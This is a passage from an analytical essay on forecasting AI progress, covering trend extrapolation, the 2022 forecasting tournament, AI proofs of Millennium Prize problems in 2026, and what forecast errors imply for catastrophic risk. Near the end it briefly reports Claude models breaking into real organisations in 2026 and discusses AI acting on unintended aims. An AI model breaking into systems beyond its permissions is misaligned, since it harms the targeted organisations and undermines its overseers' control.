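| Each unit of research, if the next 20 years bring three times as much as the last 70 | 75% |

Laplace's assumption can also make the answer too high. When *n* is 0, the rule gives even odds of success in the first year, which is absurd for a hard problem. After 70 years of failed attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, it would still give a 1.4% chance of success in the next year. The 22% is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but we know a great deal more about AI.

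### A constant level or a constant trend

"Things will go on as before" can mean that something will stay at the same level, or that it will keep changing at the same rate. The two forecasts are nearly identical for the height of adults over a decade, but very different for AI, because its abilities have been growing fast. If that growth suddenly stopped, it would break with the past as much as a sudden jump would.

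The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 6 hours by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for that date, which amounts to doubling about every seven months, METR's average rate since 2019. So the experts expected AI to keep improving, but at roughly the older, slower rate.

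Anyone extending a trend therefore has to choose which one. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. A doubter can extend that trend to conclude that AI will not transform the economy, while a believer can extend METR's to conclude that it will. Both trends could continue for some years, but they probably could not both continue once AI could do nearly all the work people do.

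Trends do end. Airliners went from about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to nearly 600 by 1960, and have hardly become faster since, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and passengers would not pay enough for the extra fuel. Someone who expects AI to level off should likewise be able to name a cause, such as the limits on how fast spending on chips can grow.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

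The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test so far of how well superforecasters and experts forecast such questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the 169 participants' forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

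| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

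If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But the results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models makes all four more likely. The forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress, which affected all four answers.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in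 both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change, as well as their knowledge of AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

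This is a success for expecting little change, but it depends on the mix of questions. Many concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose far above their 2022 levels. A rule that is right about nearly everything can still be wrong about the few fields that are changing fast, and warnings about AI concern one of those fields.

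The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Neither side can therefore use these results to show that its view of the long-run danger is more credible.

### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems

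In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Forecasters who expected no change had done well year after year. On a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, the crowd gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, and it did not. (Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's forecasts.)

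When the expert panel considered the same subject in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. Some also thought that current AI could apply known techniques but not produce the new concepts these problems required. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

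In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland noted that the problems had existed for about 100 years on average, much longer than the prize. Counting each problem's years separately, there had been one solution in 700 years. By the version of Laplace's rule that allows for a past success, that gives a chance of about 8% that at least one of the remaining six would be solved within five years. The panel's 20% was well above this, so its members had allowed for progress in AI. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one.

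A rival company did it twenty months after Hassabis spoke. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI had run the system on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, with up to 10,000 agents working at once. Like outsiders, people at OpenAI had expected too little. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

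The panel's forecasts will be awkward to score because its question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute agrees, which cannot happen until two years after publication. Mayland had noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. He will almost certainly be right about 2027, but because of the prize's rules rather than any limit on AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of *n*. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

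On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

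The mathematician Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution had been 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. An older Metaculus forecast, shown beside a question by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, had a median of 2044 and gave a one-in-four chance of a solution before mid-2030. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters on the expert panel gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

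Some of these figures look worse than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many people on Metaculus do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Events with a 10% chance should also happen one time in ten, and people chose to discuss this forecast because it failed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, events generally happened about as often as the crowd expected, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

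However, the forecasters had a strong hint, because in October AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis that already had most of the same consequences for number theory. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. In Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Claude, by contrast, put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% when someone asked, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

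One response to the proof is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. According to Häggström, Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, accepts this but replies that much more efficient AI methods may then also be easier to find than people think. A surprise about one hard problem is some reason to be less confident about how long others will take, but it doesn't show which of them will turn out to be easy.

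Williams's more important doubt is that skill at the hardest mathematics may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. An AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. This doubt fits the evidence that AI remains weaker at work that depends on judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that the same methods should work for anything developers can test conclusively, including making AI better at building AI. Williams agrees that building AI is similar to mathematics and programming, but thinks nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

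People can also overreact to a surprise. Within five days of the proof's release, bettors were giving more than a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from 5% the week before. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. A tenfold change in a week means at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

### How far expectations have risen

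The expert panel has also reconsidered how much AI will matter. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans.

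| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had expected less than the experts, nearly caught up with them. In 2025 they most often rated the level of credit cards as likeliest, and by 2026 that of electricity. Experts now give a 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 combined. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

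Forecasters who expect to raise their estimates next year should raise them now, so over time good forecasts should move down about as much as up. A single upward revision doesn't show that a forecast was mistaken, since the new evidence may have been surprising. But experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI on the 2022 tests, the panel's programming test and METR's time horizon. So many errors in the same direction suggest that they habitually underestimate AI, at least on tests that a computer can score. The spring forecasts came before the autumn's results in mathematics, so the next revision will probably be upwards too.

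### Forecasts that proved too fast

Heads of AI companies have often made the opposite mistake and predicted change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026, five had reached their deadlines, and only one, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

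Five predictions are too few to calculate anyone's success rate, especially since the website selects the loudest ones. Some of the failed predictions were also fairly close. AI was writing about 75% of new code at AI developers by July 2026, so Amodei may have been wrong mainly about the date and how far the change would spread beyond his own industry.

Three of the four failures concern how AI would change people's work, while the forecasts that proved too slow mostly concern AI's performance on tests and in mathematics, so the two records are compatible. Expecting little change has been a poor way to predict abilities that a computer can check and a much better way to predict AI's effects on ordinary jobs, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

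### What these errors imply for catastrophe

A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated its danger. Two doubters, for example, might assign different probabilities to the four claims, with each probability conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| | Human-level AI | Far beyond human level | Acts on unintended aims | Catastrophe | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
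| First doubter | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| After the surprise | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Second doubter | 90% | 90% | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |
| After the surprise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The first doubter's final estimate depended on AI falling short, so better results in mathematics more than triple it. The second already expected very capable AI but doubted what would follow, so even certainty about the first two claims changes that doubter's estimate little. The sceptics who debated with worried forecasters in 2023 were mostly like the second doubter, so telling them they were wrong about AI's progress challenges a part of the argument they had largely accepted.

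The date can matter even to the second doubter. The panel's experts thought mass death from AI was much more likely if progress was rapid, because society would have less time to adapt. Anyone who agrees and now expects faster progress should raise the last two probabilities as well. But nobody has yet tested forecasts of how well society copes with very capable AI, and we can't tell from the errors in benchmark forecasts whether people have been too hopeful or too gloomy about that.

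### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Humanity's survival in the 75 years since Turing warned about thinking machines reassures some people, but it is almost no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. For nearly all of that time, no machine could have taken control of anything important, so humanity would have survived either way.

Agents that can do a day's work alone are so new that there has been little time to learn from them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such agents bring a 10% risk of catastrophe each year or no risk at all. A year without a catastrophe is 90% likely in the first case and certain in the second, so it should lower the probability of the first case only from 50% to about 47%. Ten such years would lower it to 26%, but only if the agents stayed the same. If developers replace them every few months with more capable ones, much of the earlier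 record no longer applies.

Extinction brings a further problem, because nobody survives to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each built a machine with an even chance of destroying them, about 500 would survive, and all of those would have a perfect safety record despite the 50% risk. The record is still some evidence of safety. If another 1,000 civilisations built a harmless machine, all of them would survive, so two thirds of all survivors would come from the safe group. That is only modestly higher than the group's original share of one half, and philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own survival as even that much evidence. The problem does not arise for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, since more than seven billion people would be left to remember it.

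Smaller accidents are more informative, because people survive them and can study what went wrong. None of the Claude models that broke into real organisations in 2026 tried to avoid being shut down, which is some evidence against the worst fears about systems of that kind. If such accidents became rarer and milder as agents became more capable and gained more freedom, that would be much better evidence of safety than humanity's survival so far.
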